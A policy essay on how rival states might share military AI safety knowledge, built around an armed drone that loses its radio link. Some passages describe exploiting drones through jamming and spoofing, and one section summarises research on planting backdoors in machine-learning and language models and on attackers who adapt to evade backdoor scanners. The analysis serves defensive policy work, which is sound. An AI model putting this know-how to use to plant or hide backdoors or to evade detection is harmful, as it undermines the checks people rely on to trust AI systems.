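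Civilian AI safety research can have similar effects, according to RAND. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate an AI system's answers and developers train the system to give answers that score better. This can steer a system towards whatever the raters prefer, including Communist Party ideology. Safety research can also produce ideas that later improve performance. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese developers affected by export controls.

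Shared knowledge can also reveal what the sharer's weapons can and cannot do. Suppose the sharer supplies a test image in which a six-metre lorry 5 km away is 30 pixels long, along with test scores showing that the software needs at least 10 pixels to recognise a lorry. At 15 km, three times as far away, the lorry would be only 10 pixels long. The recipient can therefore avoid recognition by keeping its lorries more than 15 km away.

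*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that merely mentioning a safety practice can reveal a capability, and calls this "unintended capabilities disclosure". A developer that starts testing its AI for a dangerous ability probably thinks the AI might have it. Likewise, a military that announces safety trials for groups of a hundred drones probably has such groups or expects to get them soon. A rival that is more certain about the sharer's forces may act more aggressively, although governments have sometimes deliberately disclosed their strength to calm a rivalry.

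Finally, shared knowledge can show the recipient how to attack the sharer's weapons. A rival that knows a drone's range can keep its lorries out of reach, but if it also knows which paint patterns confuse the drone's software, it can protect lorries within range too. Safety features can also create weaknesses. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which made it try to fly home, and had then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. Even if they were right, a rival that knows what a drone does after losing contact can try to exploit that behaviour.

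Each kind of leakage calls for a different precaution. Repairing a fault before describing it makes an attack harder, but the description may still reveal how well the weapon works. Removing the images from a report hides the camera's performance, but the recipient can still use a training method described in the report to improve its software.

### How Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas

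The most detailed comparison of these risks is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and 21 co-authors. It covers AI safety in general, and its four risks are that cooperation could:

- advance the most capable AI anywhere in the world
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose other sensitive information
- give a rival the opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in a shared system

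The paper considers these risks in four areas of research. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps a rival gain ground | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
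|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification methods are nearly as safe, since the two sides can agree in advance which facts to check. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The main risks of verification are that inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or that a rival hides a flaw in the checking system in order to cheat. Developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find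 flaws would reduce the second risk.

Shared computers can run military projects as easily as safety research, and building them may reveal details of existing national systems. Evaluations often include techniques for getting the best performance from an AI system. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A test for a dangerous ability also gives a rival trying to build that ability a score to aim for.

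These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They also leave out the benefits of sharing, an omission that matters most for protocols. A protocol that contains only what both sides already know gives little away but also teaches the recipient little. Its main value is getting both sides to do what they already know they should do.

Weapons change several of the ratings:

- Evaluations become riskier. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid secrets by testing for things like biased or false answers, but most useful tests of a weapon involve its sensors, its targets or the enemy's countermeasures.
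- Protocols stay low-risk if they describe how an organisation works. A protocol that describes how a weapon behaves can help an enemy predict it.
- Verification becomes harder, because a military is unlikely to develop the checks for its weapons in public.
- Information about how to defeat a weapon needs a category of its own. In the framework, it falls under sensitive information, alongside secrets that would be much less useful in a battle.

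Other researchers are more optimistic about evaluations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several countries, lists risk evaluations among the areas where cooperation could benefit everyone, along with some verification mechanisms and risk-management standards. Like the framework, it covers AI in general.

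### RAND's proposals for engaging China

The nontechnical subjects that RAND prefers include frameworks for managing AI risk, which American and Chinese experts could compare because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Chinese industry alliance have each written one. The experts could also discuss "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take precautions if its AI reaches a certain level of ability, and "red lines", the levels of ability or dangerous behaviour that should cause greater concern. They could also share what they have learned about running a government safety institute.

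Of the proposals, the United States might learn most from incident reporting. All three AI regulations that China had in force when RAND wrote required some form of it, while American officials were still debating how it should work. But those regulations govern civilian services, and militaries have stronger reasons to keep their accidents secret.

RAND also argues that secrecy could be worthwhile even if China's skilled researchers will eventually make the same discoveries, because a lead of just a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. This is a good reason to withhold new techniques, but a weak one for withholding methods that are already in textbooks.

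Guest and Williams recommend some technical subjects, including how AI systems from different developers interact, how to prevent AI from seeking excessive influence, and anomaly detection, which means detecting when a system is behaving in a potentially hazardous way. They expect such research to add little to an AI system's usefulness, but that is less certain for weapons. Software that detects unusual sensor readings could make a drone hold its fire, but it could also help the drone spot a decoy. Research on interaction looks more suitable for sharing, because neither side can find out alone how its drones will react to the other's.

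### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose an operator controls an armed drone by radio as it patrols a disputed strait. The link fails because the drone has flown behind a hill, a part has broken, or somebody is jamming the signal. The drone can carry on with its mission, circle until the link returns, fly home, or ditch in the sea.

Militaries want some drones to keep operating after losing contact with their operators, which is one attraction of autonomy. But operators cannot recall a drone they cannot reach, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) points out. If two governments agree to a ceasefire while a drone is out of contact, the drone may break it. Slow communication caused the same problem with human troops in the War of 1812, when British and American forces fought the Battle of New Orleans because they had not yet heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

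A state therefore has good reason to want its rival's drones to behave safely without a communications link. How much military capability it would give away depends on the level of sharing.

### Norms and definitions

At the lowest level, the sharer proposes a norm that an armed drone should not start a new attack after losing its link. The two sides also have to define a lost link. If one military declares a link lost after two seconds of silence and the other waits five minutes, both could accept the norm and still behave very differently. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement even about what "autonomous weapons" means.

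A norm improves safety only slightly, because it contains no instructions for building anything. It can still help officials who already want more testing, since they can cite their government's public statement when arguing with colleagues. But a government that plainly ignores its own statement may weaken the norm. Agreeing on a norm gives away almost no military capability. Diplomats can do most of the work, with some help from engineers on the definitions.

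Norms about behaviour also have the advantage, which CNAS stresses, that other countries can see what a drone does even though they cannot inspect its code. If a drone attacks a ship, everyone nearby will know, but they may not know whether it had a link at the time, so its owner would have to provide evidence of that.

### Policies and procedures

Policies turn a norm into instructions. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle attack only targets an operator had already selected if it lost communications. The policy section of the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) more generally requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator, so a drone with no communications link has to stop.

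Both texts are public, so China and Russia already have them. A state could also share the procedures around them, such as who approves the drone's response to a lost link, who can change it, and which software updates require a new test. This could help a military considerably if nobody there is clearly responsible for these decisions. A document conveys most of this, although a few meetings between officials would help explain which steps matter most.

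Organisational procedures reveal little about military capability, but exact settings can reveal a lot. Suppose a shared policy states that a drone flies home in a straight line if it loses its control link for 30 seconds. A rival could clear a strait of drones by jamming their links for just over 30 seconds, or put a missile battery under their route home. The sharer should therefore disclose who chooses the settings, but not the settings.

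CNAS compares this with legal reviews of weapons. The United States encourages other countries to carry out these reviews but does not publish its own reviews of particular weapons. CNAS also warns that a rival that learns to design good tests may field more effective weapons. Sharing only high-level procedures reduces this risk but also does less to improve the rival's testing.

### Test methods and metrics

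A test engineer might cut the link at random moments, including the last second before the drone fires. The engineer might also delay or corrupt messages, or restore the link halfway through an attack. These partial failures are easy to overlook, and a drone that handles a lost link may still mishandle a garbled order. A list of such tests could prevent accidents without describing any particular drone.

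The sharer could also explain how many trials are enough. If p is the chance that the drone starts an attack after losing its link, the chance of seeing no such attack in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the probability of an attack in any one trial is below one in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a single attack. If the probability were one in a thousand, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in that many trials. Few militaries could afford 3,000 flights, so most of the trials would have to be simulations, with enough real flights to check that the simulations are realistic.

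Sharing the formula reveals nothing new, because it is in textbooks, but the choice of metric matters more. Measuring how often the drone attacks after losing its link helps to prevent accidents, while measuring how often it still completes its mission helps to build a weapon that works despite jamming. The jamming signals used in the trials are also sensitive, because they show what the state sharing them expects an enemy to transmit.

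Good testing depends partly on tacit knowledge, so engineers would probably need workshops at this level, where both sides discuss an imaginary drone. Fujimoto and Benz call for research on "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share knowledge and ways of validating systems, as a way for adversaries to cooperate. These networks would include military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders as well as scientists. Because the networks take time to build, Fujimoto and Benz want work on them to start before advanced military AI is widespread.

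### Software tools and reference designs

A reference design is a worked example that other engineers can copy or adapt. For the drone, it could be a timer circuit that is separate from the main computer:

1. The operator's station sends a short message every second. It carries a serial number and a code calculated from a secret key.
2. The circuit checks the code and rejects any message with an old serial number, so an enemy cannot record a message and replay it.
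3. Each valid message restarts the timer.
4. If the timer runs out, the circuit cuts the power to the weapon release, whatever the main computer is doing.

This design could greatly improve safety, since it still works if the targeting software has a fault. Sharing it reveals very little because its security depends on the key and not on the method. Civilian encryption works the same way. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's banking, was chosen through a public competition, and anyone can read how it works. The recipient would choose its own keys and time limit, and build the circuit itself.

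A simulator for testing lost links is much more sensitive. To be realistic, it needs models of how radio waves travel over the strait, how jammers work and how the drone flies. An engineer could use the same models to plan an attack through heavy jamming. The sharer could replace the real drone and jammers with invented ones, but then the recipient would have to supply its own models before it could trust the results.

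Bucknall and colleagues similarly think that general software for running AI tests, such as the British government's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably reveals no sensitive national information, while other infrastructure might. Sharing tools also requires more contact than sharing documents, because someone has to explain how to install them and interpret their results, and the recipient will want to check them for hidden functions. Ding found that complex devices require close technical cooperation, which applies much more to the simulator than to the timer.

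### Accounts of failures

Suppose the sharing state's drone received an order to attack a boat, then lost its link before it could fire. While the link was down, the operator saw that the boat was civilian and cancelled the order. When the link returned, the drone processed the old order before the cancellation and fired. The simple fix was to make every order expire after a few seconds.

An account of this accident could be more useful than a long testing manual, because the recipient's engineers may never have thought of the problem. Once they know about it, they can check for it in an afternoon. Such accounts can also correct misplaced confidence. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that militaries may overestimate a new technology at first and miss its errors, then underestimate it after it has improved. Commanders who hear only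 about successful trials are more likely to overestimate it.

How much the account helps an enemy depends heavily on when it is shared. Before the fault is repaired, an enemy could use the account to plan an attack: wait for an order, jam the link, and let the drone act on outdated information. Once every drone has the new software, the account is of little use to an enemy, provided that no other weapon has the same fault.

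The cause of a failure also affects how safe it is to share information about it. The Pentagon's directive lists possible causes including human error, coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A state could describe failures from human and coding errors while withholding those caused by an enemy's countermeasures. This rule would be imperfect because an enemy can sometimes imitate an accidental cause. For instance, if haze confuses a drone, an enemy might be able to confuse it with smoke.

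To share incident reports regularly, states need to agree on what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition and rules on how serious an incident must be before anyone reports it and who receives which details. Beyond weapons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities.

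For military drones, Horowitz suggests that an incidents agreement like the one NSCAI proposed could provide a forum for sharing information about where and how militaries deploy AI-enabled systems. Officers could also discuss failures there, but they would need engineers with them because a written account rarely fully explains how a fault arose.

### Raw test data and access to systems

At the highest level, the sharer would hand over complete flight records or let the recipient's engineers test the drone. The records would include video, radio signal strength, software versions and every decision the drone made. They would let the recipient check the sharer's claims and look for problems the sharer had missed.

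Sharing the video, the signal records and access to the drone would give the recipient a serious military advantage. It could train its own targeting software on the video and use the signal records to work out how much jamming would break the drone's radio link. If a 50-watt jammer broke the link from 5 km away, for example, a similar jammer 10 km away would need about 200 watts, because the signal weakens with the square of the distance. With access to the drone, the recipient's engineers could also look for weaknesses that aren't in the records.

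Sharing the raw data may add fairly little safety, because the records show how the sharer's drone behaves and the recipient's drone has different sensors and software. Once the recipient knows that old orders can survive a lost link, thousands of pages of radio measurements will not help it much. Raw data would be more useful if both sides used similar systems or wanted to investigate an accident that involved both.

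Contact is also closest at this level, because engineers might have to work together for months to understand the data.

A sealed computer could reduce the leakage. The sharer would load its test data, the recipient would load its software, and the computer would report only a score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such systems can keep test data private. But if the recipient can submit as many versions as it likes, it can work out some of the test data from how the score changes, so the sharer would have to limit the number of attempts. The recipient would have to trust that nobody could copy its software from the computer.

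### Where the levels are out of order

Leakage generally rises with each level, but the levels overlap so much that a sharer should judge each item separately.

| Level | An item that leaks little | An item that leaks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and definitions | Drones should not start attacks without a link | An announcement of safety rules for a type of drone that nobody knew existed |
| Policies and procedures | Which official approves the lost-link settings | The number of seconds before the drone turns for home |
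| Test methods and metrics | How to calculate the number of trials | The jamming signals used in the trials |
| Tools and reference designs | A timer circuit that uses the recipient's own keys | A simulator with models of real jammers |
| Accounts of failures | A redacted account of a repaired fault | A full account of a fault still in service |
| Raw data and access | Radio records from a retired drone with obsolete equipment | Video and radio records from a drone in service |

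Redacted failure reports are the clearest exception. The accident with the cancelled order can be described in two sentences: "An order sent before a link failure remained valid after the link returned. Give every order an expiry time." This does not identify the drone, its radio or the location. It reveals less than the exact lost-link policy, three levels lower, and could prevent more accidents.

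Redaction has limits, though. A recipient who doesn't know how often a fault occurred cannot judge how urgent it is. Removing the conditions under which it occurred may also remove the explanation, especially when a failure involved several small errors. Even reports that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when there are many of them. Two hundred reports a year about one type of drone, for example, would suggest that the sharer flies a great many of them.

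### Is reliability itself a military capability?

One view is that nobody can separate safety from capability, because a reliable weapon is a better weapon. Suppose 80 of a state's 100 drones work properly on a typical mission, and better testing raises the number to 95. The state now has almost 19% more working drones, as if it had bought another 19 of the old ones. The Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to demonstrate performance, capability, reliability and effectiveness together. CNAS also argues, to reassure commanders, that rigorous testing leads to more effective weapons.

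This is persuasive for most testing methods, but reliability is different from safety. A drone that reliably sinks every vessel in a strait, for example, is very dangerous. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use "safety" in the traditional engineering sense of preventing a system from harming the people and things around it. They argue that the AI field has confused this with making AI systems more capable or better at following human intentions.

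The best candidates for an exception are fail-safe functions, which stop a weapon when something goes wrong, and authorisation functions, which stop it from working without permission. Like the coded locks on nuclear weapons, the timer circuit can only prevent a weapon from being used, so it cannot help a drone find or hit a target.

The lost-link example shows how narrow this exception is. Holding fire requires only a timer and a switch. Flying home is harder, since jamming that breaks the radio link may also block satellite navigation. A drone that can navigate home without satellites can also reach a target without them. A state could therefore share the method for holding fire and leave its rival to work out how to get drones home. The rival might lose more drones as a result, which most states would accept.

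Some fail-safe functions also depend on good sensors and software. A drone that stops in unfamiliar conditions has to recognise them as unfamiliar, which is much harder than timing a loss of radio contact. Authorisation functions can have some military value too, because a lock may prevent an enemy from using a captured drone. Any of these functions could also make commanders willing to use drones more boldly, as the models of risk compensation predict.

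Reducing a safety device's false alarms can also make the weapon more useful. Suppose the timer circuit always stops the drone when the link fails, but also stops it on 10% of missions when nothing is wrong. A better design that cuts this to 1% raises the share of missions without a false alarm from 90% to 99%, so the recipient gets a tenth more of them. The sharer might prefer to explain how to make the circuit stop the drone without explaining how to avoid false alarms. But an army is unlikely to fit a device that ruins one mission in ten, just as officers disliked nuclear locks that might jam in wartime. To get the circuit into the rival's drones, the sharer may have to help make it dependable and accept that the drones will complete a few more missions.

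## Would a rival trust safety tools supplied by its adversary?

A rival has good reason to distrust any safety tool that contains its adversary's code, even if the adversary wants to prevent accidents. The adversary would like the rival's drones to be safe in peacetime and useless in a war, and a tool with a backdoor could achieve both. It would prevent accidents for years before anyone used the backdoor, so the rival could learn little from a good safety record about whether the backdoor existed.

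A hypothetical example shows when a recipient might still accept a tool. Suppose the tool would prevent 10 units of harm from accidents over ten years, a backdoor with a hidden shut-off would cause 1,000 units of harm in a war, and the chance of war in that time is 5%. The expected harm from a backdoor is then 50 units, so the tool is worth taking only if the recipient thinks the chance that it contains one is below 20%. An enemy's promise would rarely bring that estimate low enough, because states have tampered with security products before.

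### Crypto AG

From the 1950s the Swiss company Crypto AG made encryption machines. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, describes how American intelligence first used the company with its Swedish owner's consent. In 1970 American and German intelligence services secretly became its joint owners. The company exported "weak" machines, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with a realistic amount of work.

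Some customers were suspicious. In 1992 Iran detained a Crypto representative for several months, and the German service allegedly paid $1 million for the employee's release, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*. Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned the company. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned it, and was collecting technical details so that it could break the weak machines itself. Anyone who learns about a hidden weakness can exploit it, so even a hostile state has some reason not to plant one in the tools it shares.

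### The Dual_EC random number generator

Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can guess. Dual_EC is a method for turning a short random number into a long series of random numbers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it an American standard in 2006.

The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Leaving out some details, at each step it multiplies a secret number s by P to get the next secret number, and by Q to get the output. An outsider who sees the output sQ should be unable to work out sP. But someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can do it easily, because

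d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Whoever chose the points could have kept d and used a single output to predict all later ones. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the points got into the standard. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had blocked a more open way of generating it and forbidden public discussion of the idea.

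Two Microsoft cryptographers publicly described the possible backdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the method because it said it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In 2013 journalists reported on classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. By then dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual_EC. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of them. NIST (2014) dropped the method from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm", and NIST (2015) announced the final revision of that guidance.

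Both cases involved spying, and neither involved a safety tool given to prevent accidents. But that difference probably wouldn't reassure an official deciding whether to put American software in a Chinese drone.

### China's questions about the H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker, to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip (Fortune, 2025). The regulator feared that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It cited American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for this was mature, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator did not describe any backdoor found in an H20.

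Calls in Washington for chip tracking partly explain why China summoned Nvidia when it did. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) notes that some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.

Nvidia denied the allegation and added in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips should never have such features, because hackers could exploit them. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

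The denial may well be true, but a company with a secret backdoor would also deny having one. Each side also had a commercial motive, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips and China wanted its own chipmakers to grow. A proposal in Congress helped to cast doubt on a product that already existed. An American official who speculated in public about shutting down rival drones could cast similar doubt on an offer of testing software.

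### Hidden functions in trained models

Some safety tools are themselves trained AI models, such as a check that recognises when a drone has entered unfamiliar conditions. A hidden function in such a tool would be harder to find than one in ordinary software, where a patient engineer has some chance of finding it by reading the code. A trained model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together, and an engineer cannot read off what each one does.

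Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a hidden function that is rarely triggered. If one image in a billion triggers it, a million random test images have only about a 0.1% chance of including one.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient method can find some backdoors unless it also solves a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. How much the proof covers depends on what the inspector can see.

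| What the inspector can do | Which models the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see the answers | Any model | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Models trained with random Fourier features, an older and simpler method | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer of random features | It is hard to find a small, fully connected group planted in a random network |

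In the stronger result, where the inspector can read everything, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. It does not directly apply to a drone's targeting software, which would normally use a much deeper network. The weaker result does apply to such software if the supplier lets the recipient use the model but not look inside.

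Detection often works against less sophisticated backdoors. Microsoft's 2026 scanner for language models found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). At those rates, a clean scan could lower a recipient's suspicion from 50% to about 11%, low enough to accept the tool in the hypothetical calculation.

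But those 41 models had backdoors with a fixed output, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. An intelligence service would presumably study the scanner before planting a backdoor. In Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a method that reads only the weights identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the method. A clean scan should therefore barely reduce the recipient's suspicion of an attacker who can adapt to the scanner.

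Watching a model's output is an even weaker check. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to Harry Potter.

A recipient that trains its own model is in a better position, even if it uses the sharer's data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proves that if a defender has full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, it can repeat the attacker's training and recover the rule that sets off the backdoor. In experiments on four language models, every effective backdoor could be recovered. But the proof does not help a defender discover that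 a backdoor exists, and the defender may get the examples only after an attack. It also does not protect a recipient that accepts a finished model, because the supplier could have tampered with the weights or the random numbers.

### What the sharer has to fear

The sharer also has reasons to distrust the recipient. The recipient could falsely report that its patrol drones lose their targets in haze, hoping that the sharer's ships will rely on that report. It could also invent a fault to find out how the sharer solved a similar one, or hide its worst failures to look stronger.

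Some reports are easy to check. If a drone hits a ship, other countries will know, and if one system keeps following old orders after losing its radio link, engineers can look for the same fault in another. A false report wastes a few days' work if the state receiving it uses it only as a suggestion for its own tests, but does much more harm if that state plans its defences around it.

The motives behind a recipient's questions are harder to judge. A recipient that asks whether a testing tool works in snow may have a cold border to patrol, or may want to know whether the sharer has prepared to fight there. Both motives can be present, as they were when American scientists visited Chinese nuclear sites and reported what they saw. The sharer need not guess the motive if it gives only answers it would accept a spy having, though this rule will sometimes leave an honest engineer without help.

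### Share the concept and let the recipient build the tool

The simplest way for a recipient to avoid hidden code is to take the idea and write the software itself. Russia used domestically built equipment in the TOBOS warhead-monitoring project. Pakistan feared that American locks might contain a kill switch, and says it designed its own locks.

Dual_EC shows that a concept can also contain a trap. The weakness lay in two points given in the published standard, so programmers who followed the standard built the weakness into their own products. They could have avoided it by generating new points. A recipient should therefore choose its own keys, time limits and other constants, and be suspicious of any number the sharer will not explain.

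The recipient still has to trust that the advice is sound and reasonably complete. The sharer could leave out of its list of test conditions the one in which it knows such drones fail. The omission would do little damage if the recipient adds the list to its own tests, but it could be disastrous if the recipient drops its own tests to save money. Building the tool also takes skilled engineers, so this remedy suits China better than a country that has few.

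### Publish the source code

Publishing the code lets anyone, including the recipient's engineers, search it for hidden functions. Those engineers should compile the program themselves, since a ready-made copy might not match the published code.

This remedy works only if competent people read the code and officials listen to them. The full Dual_EC design was public, and academics criticised its quality in 2006, before anyone publicly described the backdoor. NIST still took more than six years after the 2007 warning to drop Dual_EC from its draft guidance.

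Source code is not enough to verify a trained model, because a backdoor can be hidden in the weights. Publishing the weights and training data as well would help against ordinary backdoors, but not against the strongest ones that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. They also show that some of their backdoors survive a little extra training, so the recipient cannot rely on that to remove one. The recipient could instead retrain the model from scratch with its own random numbers. It would then have to trust only the training data and the published method, but retraining might cost nearly as much as developing its own tool.

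### Use software with machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument about a program, written so that a second program, called a proof checker, can verify every step. The recipient can run the checker on its own computers, so it does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. This makes such proofs unusually suitable for sharing between rival states.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs concern compiled code, the form that a computer runs, so the recipient need not trust the step that translates source code into it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*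 (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and show only that these exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on inputs smaller than 64 MB in a mathematical model of one kind of computer.

A program can satisfy all of this and still contain a backdoor. Dual_EC, for example, could run without ever crashing while producing numbers the NSA could predict. The recipient must therefore read the statement the proof establishes, and preferably write it.

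The main obstacle to verifying a trained model is writing a formal statement of what it must do. Engineers might prove that the software running a targeting network never crashes, but they cannot express "attack only tanks" as a formula about pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues identify a related problem with certifying that small changes to an image will not fool a model. A dishonest trainer can in principle produce a model that looks just like a robust one but can be fooled by a tiny change to any input.

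Proofs suit the simple devices around a model much better than the model itself. For example, a timer might cut power to a drone's weapon after the drone loses its link. Engineers could try to prove that the weapon never fires without a recent valid message, whatever the targeting software does. The recipient would still have to trust the proof checker and confirm that the real circuit matches the mathematical description.

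### Use a neutral third party

The two rivals could ask a laboratory in a neutral country to inspect the tool. Crypto AG is a warning, because Switzerland's reputation for neutrality made a Swiss company attractive cover for foreign intelligence. GPDel believes that the Swiss authorities never received weak machines. It stresses that they could check the machines and even influence their design, which foreign customers could not do to the same extent.

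Approval by an international body also does not guarantee that a tool is safe. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries voting at the International Organization for Standardization approved a draft standard on random numbers. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. Two years later, the organisation published a standard that included Dual_EC. An inspector can also lack the necessary expertise. Kelsey wrote in the notes to one draft that the mathematics was beyond "the limit of my competence", and asked NSA staff and others for help.

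A joint laboratory with inspectors from both rivals would be safer than one that relies on neutral staff, because each side could trust its own people to examine the tool, though it would have to let the other side's inspectors watch them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a neater solution for the random numbers used in training, in which several computers generate the numbers together and the result is sound if at least one computer follows the protocol. The recipient could run one of the computers itself.

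### Test jointly on systems that neither side fields

Two militaries could buy the same civilian drone, train simple software to distinguish ferries from fishing boats, and test it together. Neither would gain much by sabotaging a drone that won't be used in war. They could also check how well their testing methods work. One team would hide 20 faults in the software and count how many the other team found, and then they would swap roles. If a method found 18, both militaries could have some confidence in it without relying on its inventor's claims.

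Each side would still have to trust that the other was sharing its best methods, and that methods that worked on a ferry detector would work on a weapon. Engineers would also learn about one another's skills and habits, which would interest intelligence services.

The meetings may be the hardest part to arrange. Competition between China and the United States has derailed their official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from the two countries did meet in July 2026 at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. A similar centre could host drone trials, but serving military engineers could attend only with both governments' permission.

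## What do export controls and other laws allow?

American law lets officials and engineers share safety knowledge with China or Russia if it is already public. To share most other knowledge about testing a particular weapon, they need an exception from a senior official, and sometimes from the president. Congress and federal agencies wrote these rules mainly to stop arms sales and spying, so several of them can apply to a document meant to prevent accidents.

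### Arms-export rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military equipment on the US Munitions List, including armed drones and their targeting systems. The regulations also cover technical data and defence services, which safety engineers are more likely to provide than weapons.

Technical data is information required to design, build, operate, repair or test a listed weapon. The definition in the government's online text, eCFR's *Technical data*, also includes software directly related to the weapon and classified information about it. It excludes general principles taught in schools and universities, general descriptions of a system, and anything in the public domain. An engineer can therefore share the formula for calculating how many trials are enough, but not the jamming signals for testing a particular drone. A checklist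 that includes cutting the radio link just before the drone fires is harder to classify. It would suit almost any drone, but if engineers wrote it for one model, the State Department could regard it as required for testing that model.

A defence service is help, including training, that an American gives a foreigner in designing, testing or using a weapon. It can need approval even if all the information involved is public. An engineer may send a Chinese drone team a textbook, but needs approval to help the team apply it to its drone. The "negative guidance" that Americans gave French weapons scientists would count as a defence service if it concerned a drone.

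The United States usually denies requests for approval involving China or Russia. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets a policy of denying licences for certain countries and rules out most exemptions for them. China has long been one of these countries, and the State Department (2021) added Russia after determining that its government had used chemical weapons. A statute passed after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 also prohibits arms sales to China, according to a Congressional Research Service text published by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The president can lift that ban by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest, and presidents have done this for satellites.

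American companies have already got into trouble for helping China understand a failure. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed near its launch site and killed villagers. Insurers wanted an independent review, so a committee led by Loral examined the crash and sent its findings to China without a licence. The State Department objected that advice on making a space rocket more reliable could also improve a missile. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. Anyone proposing to send China an account of a failed drone trial would have to explain how this differed from Loral's case.

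### When a conversation is an export

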